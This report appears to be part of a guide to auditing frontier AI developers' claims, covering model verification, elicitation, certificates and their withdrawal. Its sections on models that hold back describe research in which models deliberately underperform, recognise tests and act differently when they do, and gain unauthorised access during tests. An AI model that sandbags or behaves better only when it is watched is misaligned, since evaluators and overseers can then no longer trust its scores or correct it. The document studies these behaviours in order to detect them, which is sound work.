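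For a closed model, saved answers are usually the only reference an outsider can have. An auditor who can run the weights has more precise methods. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it against many, typically 100, from a reference copy. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank. *DiFR* (2025) points out that if the auditor also fixes the seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, the same model should write almost the same text.

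*TOPLOC* goes further and stores a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations, using only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its experiments, it detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Checking the fingerprint requires the model's weights, so an auditor working on the developer's premises could use the method but the bank could not.

Comparing outputs is less reliable if the provider is dishonest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that such tests withstand some countermeasures but fail against others, and that the probabilities a model assigns to its words give stronger evidence when the provider reveals them. The auditor should at least send typical customer requests from an ordinary account, so that the provider has no reason to treat them differently.

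### Proving which model ran

Statistical tests estimate whether two models are the same. If the developer publishes a hash of the model's weights before the test, cryptography and special hardware can tie the result to those weights.

The hash commits the developer to one model, but it does not show which model took the test or which one answers customers, so the auditor also needs evidence linking the hash to the computation. The hash should also cover more than the weights. The commitment in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) includes the number format, the provider's hidden instructions to the model and the rule for choosing words. Changing any of these can alter what the customer gets.

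One way to make the connection is to run the test in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a public program that anyone can inspect and creates an encryption key.
2. The chip signs a report of which program is running, which is called hardware attestation. The developer and the auditor check the signature.
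3. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. Neither sees the other's material.
4. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, under the chip's signature.
5. When customers later use the model, another enclave refuses to load weights with a different hash, and it signs each answer.

This would have suited FrontierMath, because Epoch could have kept its problems private without asking OpenAI to hand over a model. But everyone has to trust the company behind the hardware, which for the prototype is Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several makers' hardware so that readers can choose which to trust, but a flaw in any one of them could then leak the model or the questions. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*,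 a blog post by the software company noze, attestation on Nvidia's H100 chip is not claimed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. This limitation matters more here than in most uses, because the party with a motive to cheat may own the building where the chip is kept.

The prototype could run Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, only in compressed form. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). An enclave can attest that the compressed version came from the original. But testing a weaker copy makes a claim that the model *cannot* do something seem better supported than it is.

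The other approach, a zero-knowledge proof, needs no trusted chip. It convinces a reader that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, translate a model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that hold only if every step of its calculation is right. Their software takes the secret weights and a public question and produces a short proof that weights with a given hash gave a particular answer. The developer repeats this for every question and publishes all the proofs, so that anyone can work out the score. A further proof can hide the individual answers and confirm only the total.

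A customer can later challenge the developer to prove that the same weights produced an answer the customer received. If the developer passes 59 challenges on randomly chosen answers, the zero-success calculation given earlier lets the customer be 95% confident that a substitute model wrote fewer than 5% of all the answers received.

When South and colleagues published this method in February 2024, it was far too slow for real language models. Their model had 250,000 parameters, and proving one token took 46 minutes. At that rate, proving a thousand one-token answers would have taken one machine about 32 days. The methods have improved greatly since. In November 2026, Anthropic and several academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve, which proves that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype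 for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on a version of Llama 4 Maverick with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), published the same month, describes a system that proves replies from a model with 32 billion parameters.

| Method | What it proves | What a reader must still trust | Cost | Largest language model shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
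| Published hash | The developer had chosen these exact weights by this date | Whoever says that the tested and deployed models match the hash | Almost nothing | Any size |
| Enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | These weights, this code and these questions gave this score | The hardware's maker, and that nobody has broken into the enclave | About 48 times as much per token as an ordinary GPU | 8 billion parameters, compressed |
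| Zero-knowledge proof (South and colleagues) | Weights with this hash gave these answers | The cryptography and the proving software | 46 minutes per token | 250,000 parameters |
| FlashProve | An integer version of the model gives this token or reply | The same, and that the integer version behaves like the one in service | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary use | 400 billion parameters |
| Sable | An integer version wrote every token of this reply | As for FlashProve | 41 to 50 times the computing time of the reply | 32 billion parameters |

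(*Attestable Audits* puts its cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but in its own price table that ratio belongs to an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on GPUs could bring the ratio down to about five.)

The main weakness of the two newest systems is that they prove a statement about a modified copy of the model. Commercial services calculate with rounded decimal numbers, and the rounding can vary slightly with the hardware and the number of simultaneous users. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's researchers examined 192 replies from the ordinary version of their model, and none matched the whole-number version's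 first choice at every position. Solberg's whole-number model matched the original's first choice at 86.3% of positions.

A developer can avoid this problem by serving the whole-number version to everybody. Solberg's software for doing so generated text about as fast as a common compressed version when serving one user, and at 79% of that version's speed when serving 32. The auditor would then have to test the whole-number version too. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal them, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights.

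Neither system has yet been demonstrated on anything like the intrusion exercises. If each of the 181 attempts used a million tokens, FlashProve, at 110 tokens per second, would need one GPU for about 19 days, which any large developer could afford. But FlashProve was tested on passages of 1,024 tokens, and the longest passage in Sable's tests was 16,384 tokens. An agent that works on a network for six hours has to keep much more text in its context. FlashProve is also unmaintained research software, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it for Claude.

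Methods that need less computing check only a random part of the calculation, so, like replaying random steps of training, they catch large faults much more reliably than small ones. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Its method took a few thousandths of a second to prove one reply from a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for an earlier method. Song uses sampling to check the ordinary version of a model instead of a whole-number copy. Under his default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation and still pass, so the check would catch a provider that had swapped the whole model but not one that skipped a third of the work. Song's largest complete proofs also cover much smaller models than FlashProve's.

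PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that this work could help build tools for auditors and regulators. It could establish whether the deployed model is the one that was tested, which now often depends on the developer's word. But proof that a test was run does not show that the test was good. South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". An enclave would sign a score of 0% on the intrusion exercises even if the testers had forgotten to give the model any hacking tools.

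### Tests that did not try hard enough

A model may fail exercises it could have completed with better prompts, better tools or a little more training. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that most of the improvements they examined raised scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. The gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the choice of harness still matters for the newest models.

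An auditor can check whether the score had stopped rising, though it cannot show that nobody will ever find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. Suppose the two specialists preparing the intrusion test raise the model's success rate on practice exercises from 1% in the first week to 2.5% in the second and 4% in the third. The model is still under the 5% limit, but another week of work might push it over, so the auditor should not pass the claim yet. Weekly figures of 3%, 3.4% and 3.4% would be much more reassuring.

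The testers' effort should also be in proportion to the effort attackers will make. Two specialists working for three weeks is a serious attempt for a short audit, but after release, thousands of people will try things that neither specialist thought of, and some will share what works. The certificate should therefore state how many people tested the model and for how many weeks, so that an insurer can judge whether the attackers it worries about would do more.

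### Models that hold back

A low score can also result from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test by the model or its developer. A developer has a motive to sandbag when a high score would oblige it to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. The auditor can limit this risk by doing the elicitation itself.

Researchers have also seen models sandbag in experiments. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave models an arithmetic test and let them read a document about what would happen afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 34% of the questions right when the document said that a high score would lead the developers to remove the model's arithmetic skills, and 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well. Because the researchers supplied the motive, the result shows that a model can sandbag but is only weak evidence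 of how often models do so unprompted.

A model can more easily behave differently in a test if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

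Models also sometimes mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. In a joint study published in September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI followed a model through an experimental OpenAI training run. The share of test attempts in which its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. A few weeks later, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown such awareness in about 13% of the conversations in an automated test. G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”* ("I think you're testing me") reports that the model's output included a request for its testers to be honest about what was going on. The 20.6% and 13% figures come from different tests, so they do not show that one model is more aware than the other.

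Both may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. A mention can also be a false alarm, so the auditor should count mentions in real use as well. A model can tell tests from real use if it mentions tests in 20% of evaluations and 1% of customer sessions, but it is guessing if the rate is 20% in both.

The same joint study provides the best evidence that awareness changes behaviour. A model took fewer covert actions when researchers edited its reasoning to make it more convinced it was in an evaluation, and more when they removed such thoughts. This effect can distort test results. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 4% of the time otherwise. The auditor will measure a rate of 2% if the model recognises half of the tests, and 0.2%, a twentieth of the true rate in use, if it recognises 95% of them.

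The evidence on models released in 2026 is less precise but more worrying. According to Anthropic's February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early testing that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The same month, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI's trouble in telling whether a model thought it was in an alignment evaluation, described earlier, fits this pattern.

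### How an auditor can respond

The best response to a claim that a model cannot do something is to train the model further. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability and then tried to recover it. Training on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Better prompts did not consistently bring out the hidden abilities, but training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in all the models that were holding back. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

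That ambiguity matters little for the intrusion claim, which is about the most the model can do. If the model exceeds the limit after a little training, the claim fails, whatever kept the model under the limit before. The ambiguity matters much more for a claim about what a model tends to do, because the auditor then needs to know whether the model was hiding something.

Training has other limits. Someone has to supply correct demonstrations, which gets harder as models approach or pass the best human specialists. A model that learns from its own attempts instead needs at least a few successes. The training might also teach a new skill rather than reveal one the model already had. The auditor can check for this by giving the same training to an older model known to lack the skill. If the older model doesn't improve, the newer one probably had most of the ability already. Researchers deliberately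 made the models in these studies sandbag, so a model that learned to hold back by itself might be harder to train to show its full ability.

Removing the safeguards deals with ordinary refusals, but it does not help if the model tries and fails because of a poor harness, or underperforms for reasons unrelated to refusal training. It also means that the tested version is not the one on sale, so the developer should hash both versions and record how it made one from the other. Schnabl and colleagues say that their enclave's preparation step, which attests to compression, could also cover further training.

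An auditor with white-box access can look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, which suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. In the auditing game, methods of this kind looked promising in early experiments but were not reliable enough to identify the sandbagging models. An auditor can treat a worrying signal as a reason to investigate, but can conclude little from finding none.

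Testers can also make their tests more like real work, which Anthropic called urgent after its experience with Sonnet 4.5. Tests built from real customer sessions, with personal details removed, are harder for a model to recognise as tests than invented scenarios, such as a two-person company hiding something suspicious. But realistic tests take more resources to build as models improve, and some situations are hard to stage convincingly. For example, a test may give a new AI agent the means to disable its own monitoring and leave it unsupervised, which few real companies would do.

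Evidence from real use is the closest equivalent to driving the Volkswagens on ordinary roads. It is best suited to claims about tendencies, provided that the monitors work, and the auditor can compare it with the test results. If a model leaves its monitoring software alone in every test but interferes with it in one real session in 5,000, the tests missed that behavior. Logs of real use can't support the claim that a model is unable to break into networks, because few customers ask it to and the safeguards block most of those requests. The bank would therefore expect a year without a break-in whether or not the model has the skill.

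## Weighing the evidence, issuing the certificate and withdrawing it

The auditor of the intrusion claim may end up with test scores, training records, logs, interview notes and a signed letter from management. The auditor should weigh each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, so a letter that sincere managers would sign in either case adds little.

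A staff survey may also be weak evidence. Anthropic cited one in its February 2026 risk report, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected to the survey's sample size, its framing and the granularity of its questions.

### Evidence that shares a fault

An auditor who adds up evidence can easily count the same thing twice. Suppose the developer, an outside laboratory and the auditor each test the model, and all three results favour the claim. Each result was certain if the claim is true and 20% likely if it is false. If the results are independent, together they favour the claim by

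1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 125 to 1

But all three teams tested a checkpoint that the developer supplied. Suppose a false claim carries a 10% chance that this was the wrong checkpoint, a weaker one that would give every team a favourable result. The chance of three favourable results from a false claim is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 10.7%

and the ratio falls to about 9 to 1. A bank that began 80% confident should now be about 97% confident, not 99.8%. That may look like a small difference, but it means the claim has a 1 in 38 chance of being false instead of 1 in 500.

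The auditor now has time for one more piece of work.

| What the auditor adds, if it also favours the claim | Ratio in favour of the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 to 1 |
| A fourth test of the same checkpoint | 10 to 1 |
| Interviews that would be favourable half the time if the claim were false, whichever checkpoint the teams tested | 19 to 1 |
| A comparison with the deployed model that catches a wrong checkpoint nine times in ten | 58 to 1 |

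The interviews alone are much weaker evidence than a single test, at 2 to 1 compared with 5 to 1. They still add more than a fourth test would, because they would not be affected if the tests had been run on the wrong checkpoint. No number of further tests on the same checkpoint could raise the ratio above 10 to 1.

The 10% is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a 1% chance of a wrong checkpoint, the ratio would be 56 to 1, and with a 20% chance about 5 to 1. An auditor should therefore list what the sources share, such as a checkpoint, a set of questions, an AI grader or a contractor, before working out the exact error rate of each one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The same evaluation partner had built all the tests, and a misconfiguration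 had connected them to the open internet.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses cumulative fusion for independent sources and averaging fusion for dependent ones. Each source adds to confidence under cumulative fusion, while under averaging fusion three sources that agree count for no more than one. The three tests of the intrusion claim are partly dependent, and modelling the shared fault separately, as in the calculation above, handles such cases better than choosing one rule.

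### Confidence in a whole argument

A safety case has many steps, and the auditor has to judge them together. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes alternative arguments, in which each piece of evidence supports the conclusion by itself, from complementary ones, in which the conclusion needs every piece. The three tests are alternatives. But the argument for the larger claim, that a model cannot break into networks, is complementary because it requires the right exercises, a good harness and enough elicitation.

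Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through part of an argument much like this one, that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The part had seven components, all of them necessary. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component:

0.993⁷ ≈ 95%

Adding up the doubts gives almost the same answer, since seven doubts of 0.7% come to 4.9%. If the auditor is 97% confident in each of the seven components, confidence in the conclusion is only about 81%. A complete safety case has many more than seven components.

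The multiplication assumes that the components fail independently. Shared causes have the opposite effect here from their effect on the three tests. If one mistake would undermine all seven components, the doubts about them overlap, and the total doubt is smaller than the sum. The sum is the worst case however the components are related, so it is the safer figure to use.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method that Barrett and colleagues applied, calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon. Suppose an auditor is 99% confident in each of six components and 80% confident in the seventh, that the testers tried hard enough. Overall confidence is 75%. Raising confidence in one of the six to 99.9% brings the overall figure to 76%, while raising confidence in the seventh to 90% brings it to 85%. Even an auditor who distrusts the exact figures can use them to decide what to examine next.

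One established way to get the figures is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see each other's reasons and revise. Barrett and colleagues propose replacing the experts with language models, so that others can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning. But several copies of one model are likely to share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

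Some critics doubt that anyone should produce such numbers. *Assurance 2.0* discusses a review by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in arguments of this kind. They got implausible results from every proposal by making small changes to its own examples. Nobody can check the inputs either. To tell whether an auditor's "99.3%" is really 97%, an overseer would need hundreds of similar judgements whose outcomes were known, and AI auditing has nothing like that record. Barrett and colleagues themselves found it very difficult to get credible numbers, though they thought trying to produce them improved the safety case.

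Expressing confidence in words avoids false precision but can hide how confidence in separate claims combines. *Assurance 2.0* gives an example in which 15 to 25 claims, all held with "high" confidence, might together justify only "medium". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful aims that they pursue in most situations. It supports this with four arguments, each of which alone shows at most that such misalignment is "unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is legitimate if they are reasonably independent. But the report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If so, both the tests of the current models and the good record of earlier ones could be misleading for the same reason.

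An auditor should probably publish numbers for what it measured, such as a success rate and its interval, and describe the remaining doubts in words, with the most serious first. The percentages that look invented can stay in the working papers, where they help the audit team find weak steps.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how much deception an audit could have caught. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

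| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Forecast of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policies | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Already achievable |
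| AAL-2, moderate | At least months | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; computing records; safety cases; interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked tests; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware supply | Possibly early 2027, with investment |
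| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with investment |

The levels differ on the wrong-checkpoint problem. An AAL-1 auditor largely takes the developer's word for which model it received. At AAL-2, the auditor compares the tested model with the deployed one. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy a reader who had a great deal at stake and believed the company would cheat whenever it could. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of the most capable systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They acknowledge that some other professions would not count AAL-1 work as an audit.

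By late November 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit labelled AAL-2. Parts of such an audit have been done, mostly later than forecast. METR's pilot of February and March 2026 examined four companies, not just their released models, but each company approved what METR could disclose about it. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic used interviews and computing records, as AAL-2 requires, but addressed only one question about the pace of research. METR gained employee-level access at Anthropic in October, and OpenAI reached agreements with evaluators in November. According to thezvi, Apollo will publish two reports from its four months at OpenAI, including the questions it could not assess. Those results should therefore come in 2027.

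The AAL-2 forecast was therefore about right on what was feasible and roughly half a year early on what developers would allow. It was conditional on standard methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. Developers and evaluators have made progress on protecting trade secrets, with narrower categories of redaction, but there is still no standard method.

Early 2027 looks too soon for AAL-3. METR's access at Anthropic is the deepest so far, but it excludes model architecture, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes METR as the only evaluator at that tier. Someone other than the developer must also pay for an AAL-3 audit. Funding is less of a problem than it was, since METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Monitoring is a harder obstacle, because an AAL-3 auditor has to assume that it works. Three-week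 attacks on Anthropic's monitoring systems in March and OpenAI's in October both found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its publications. AAL-4 by late 2027 is even less likely, because it depends on hardware checks that researchers have so far shown only on small models.

### What form the conclusion can take

AI auditors can borrow accountants' standard forms for stating conclusions. With reasonable assurance, the auditor has done enough work to state a positive opinion, such as "the claim is correct". With limited assurance, the auditor has done less work and states only that it found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. In Brundage and colleagues' sample AAL-1 conclusion, which takes the weaker form, the auditor reports that after three weeks "we found no evidence" that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack. A hurried reader may take this to mean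 that the system cannot do so.

An auditor also has four possible opinions.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example for the intrusion claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The evidence supports the claim without important exceptions | The model completes 3 of the 181 exercises, and customers receive the same model |
| Qualified | The claim holds except in one stated respect | The count is sound, but the auditor could not confirm which version customers in Asia receive |
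| Adverse | The claim is wrong in a way that affects all of it | The model completes 20 exercises |
| No opinion | The auditor could not get enough evidence to judge | The developer will not let the auditor compare the tested model with the deployed one |

Accountants reserve "no opinion" for serious gaps in the evidence, so readers should not treat it as a neutral result. If the developer refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference.

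An auditor can also deny a certificate without showing that the claim is false. Under the agreed rules, five successes out of 181 are enough to deny it, but that is a rate of only 2.8%. The auditor would need about 15 successes to show with 95% confidence that the true rate exceeds 5%. If there are between 5 and 14, the auditor should report that the test did not support the claim. METR's May 2026 review made this kind of finding when it concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. The finding was close to an adverse opinion on the argument, but it did not by itself show that the risk was high.

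METR's November review resembles a qualified opinion, because METR agreed that the risk was low but had a reservation about the early warning threshold. The comparison is loose, because METR does not use the accountants' terms and no overseer checks its wording.

LRQA, an assurance company, does use one of them. It carried out a limited-assurance review of how the company Krew governs its AI agent, while a second firm, Coval, ran more than 5,000 simulated conversations with consumers. LRQA reports error rates of fewer than ten in 10,000. It is good practice that the two firms supplied different kinds of evidence. But "limited assurance" applies only to the governance review, and a reader who sees both results together could easily think it covers the simulations.

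### A certificate for the intrusion claim

Most of the work in drafting a certificate goes into stating its limits. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, set a good example by stating theirs in the first two paragraphs, so readers know how far to rely on the rest. They say that they read only Anthropic's internal report, that their review was relatively lightweight and that Anthropic could have vetoed it. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its comments led to minor changes but not to different conclusions.

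The following certificate uses the details of the intrusion claim agreed earlier. The results, dates and access are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model completes fewer than 5% of a defined set of network-intrusion exercises per attempt, with all customer safeguards on |
| System | The version on public sale on 1 December 2026, with the version number and hash given in the register |
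| Opinion | Unqualified. The model completed 3 of 181 exercises. We are 95% confident that its true rate was below 4.2% |
| Assurance | Reasonable for the success rate, which we measured ourselves. Limited for the developer's statement that it did not train the model to fail such exercises: we found nothing to contradict it |
| Effort | Two specialists improved the prompts and tools for three weeks. In the last week, the success rate on practice exercises stopped rising |
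| Access | Queries to the deployed service and to the supplied version; a sample of reward records; eight interviews. We did not have access to the weights |
| Assumptions | All customers receive this version. No customer can switch off the safeguards. Nobody outside our team saw the exercises before the test |
| Exclusions | The model with its safeguards removed or bypassed; kinds of network not in the exercises; products that combine several AI agents; the developer's other models, including internal ones |
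| Independence | The overseer assigned us and paid us from a central pool. The developer corrected two factual errors, redacted the exercise names and could not veto publication |
| Validity | From 15 January to 15 July 2027, unless we suspend or withdraw it sooner. The public register shows its current status |

The certificate gives two assurance levels because the auditor tested the success rate but mostly took the statement about training on trust. With a single level, readers would trust either the statement about training too much or the success rate too little.

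Each assumption should be specific enough that someone could find out if it is false. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage in 2025, it asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR could not publish the answers at the time. An auditor under the same restriction should at least publish the questions.

Some readers will object that the exclusions leave very little, which is a fair complaint about the claim. The certificate does not cover jailbreaks, which a criminal would try first, so a bank that wants to know whether criminals could misuse the model should also ask the developer for a safeguard claim. The auditor could not just have widened the conclusion. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test.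 Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation at each step.

A full report should support the one-page certificate. Brundage and colleagues want it to set out the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, the reasoning and the recommended fixes, in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to reproduce the key steps. They would give the board the whole report, and they suggest that the auditor attest that the public summary is fair if the developer writes it.

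### What existing certificates cover

A developer can already display several certificates, but none of them would establish the intrusion claim.

| Certificate or report | What the assessor examines | What it leaves open | How it stays current |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's system for managing AI, such as its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments | What any particular model can do | Usually lasts three years, with yearly checks |
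| SOC 2 | A service company's controls over security and, if it chooses, matters such as confidentiality and privacy | What the model does when its servers are secure and working normally | Covers one date or a past period; customers usually expect a new report each year |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent, including technical tests of its behaviour | The same model in other products; changes since the last test | New technical tests every quarter |
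| BSI's performance assessment | A finished application, such as a chatbot: its accuracy, consistency, relevance and toxicity | Abilities that the application's owner did not ask about | A new assessment |
| BSI's risk management assessment | How well a company manages the risks of one AI product | Whether the product would pass a demanding test | A new assessment |

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers an organisation's process for managing AI. Legara (2026), in *What boards should demand from AI*, distinguishes an audit of whether that process meets the standard from an audit of whether a specific model performs within approved limits. A certified developer could find that its model completes 30% of the intrusion exercises, record the risk and release the model anyway. Its certificate would still be valid if it had handled the decision as its own management system requires.

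SOC 2 reports, which American accountants write about companies that handle other firms' data, are similarly easy to misread. A SOC 2 report gives a bank good evidence that a supplier protects the records of the bank's customers. If the auditor examined the systems where an AI developer keeps its model's weights, the report is also some evidence that thieves could not easily copy them. But it does not show that the model is safe, because a dangerous model can run on secure servers.

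AIUC-1 comes closer, because it includes tests of what an agent does. Quarterly retesting limits how old the evidence can be, but a developer that changes the model the day after a test could sell the new version untested for almost three months. The joint offering with SOC 2 combines evidence about the company with evidence about the product, so a buyer should check which assessment each finding came from.

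The British Standards Institution (BSI) launched its schemes in October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* explains that the performance assessment tests the finished application because a company's own data, prompts and filters can change how the underlying model behaves. A third scheme, for high-risk biometric systems, helps companies prepare for the EU's formal assessment, but BSI cannot yet issue the resulting certificate. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. Many of those leaders would presumably not ask what the organisation had validated, and Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system.

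### When a certificate should end

A certificate can become misleading within days because developers change their systems often. Brundage and colleagues want "live" certificates that list the conditions they depend on and whose status drops automatically when one of those conditions changes. The auditor and the developer can agree in advance what each change will trigger.

| Event | What the auditor does | What readers can still rely on |
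|---|---|---|
| The end date passes | Lets the certificate expire | The claim as it stood on the test date |
| A new model version replaces the old one | Ends the certificate for the service | The claim for the old version, where customers still use it |
| The developer changes safeguards, tools or hidden instructions | Suspends the certificate and reruns part of the test | The claim up to the date of the change |
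| A serious incident falls within the claim's scope | Suspends the certificate and investigates | Nothing firm until the investigation ends |
| Somebody finds a fault in the test | Suspends the certificate and recalculates the result | Whatever the sound part of the test supports |
| The developer gave the auditor false information | Withdraws the certificate from its date of issue | Nothing |

A full audit after every change is impossible. METR, one of the busiest evaluators, lists eight reviews, evaluations and monitoring exercises between March and November 2026, covering two developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest yearly or half-yearly checks for matters that change slowly, such as safety culture, a review after each release or incident, and automated monitoring of the service itself. They also warn against overreacting to small changes, and note that there is no consensus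 on how large a change must be to require a new certificate.

A short rerun can help check changes to safeguards. Suppose the auditor repeats 30 exercises and investigates if the model completes at least three. If the change has raised the true success rate to 20%, the rerun will trigger an investigation about 96% of the time. If the rate is unchanged at 1.7%, the chance is about 1%. But if the rate has risen to 7%, which is enough to make the claim false, the rerun will miss it about two times in three. Since small changes can go undetected and accumulate, the certificate needs an end date even if no rerun triggers an investigation.

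Incidents also need judgement, because the intrusion claim allows for some successes and one real break-in would not make it false. The auditor has to find out whether the model did something that the exercises should have covered. If a customer found a tool that makes break-ins easy, the test missed something important and the certificate should be withdrawn. If the attacker used a jailbreak, the claim still holds, but the bank will want to know about it.

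If a certified safeguard turns out to have been missing, the auditor should state the whole period for which the certificate's conclusion was unsupported. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had previously missed in its classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests. Anthropic revised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". If a certificate had covered those filters, ending it from the date of discovery would not have been enough, because customers would also have relied on it during the eleven months.

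A faulty test can undo a certificate even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose an engineer discovers that 40 of the 181 exercises were impossible because the hidden text was missing. That leaves 3 successes in 141 sound exercises, and the upper limit on the model's true rate rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, too high to support the claim. The auditor can draw 40 replacements at random, run them in the same way and still allow at most four successes in 181. It must replace all the broken exercises and decide which ones are broken without considering how replacing them would affect the result.

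A developer's search for incidents can miss some. Anthropic first relied on AI agents to search for real break-ins during tests. That search found three but missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An auditor that relied on the first search would have had to correct its report, and it would have learned of the missing transcripts only because someone outside the company had asked for the files.

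### Who must be told

The developer should receive the notice only a few days before anyone else, so that it can point out errors, but it should not be able to stop the notice. Brundage and colleagues want developers to warn auditors of planned changes, and the contract should also require developers to report incidents and newly discovered faults.

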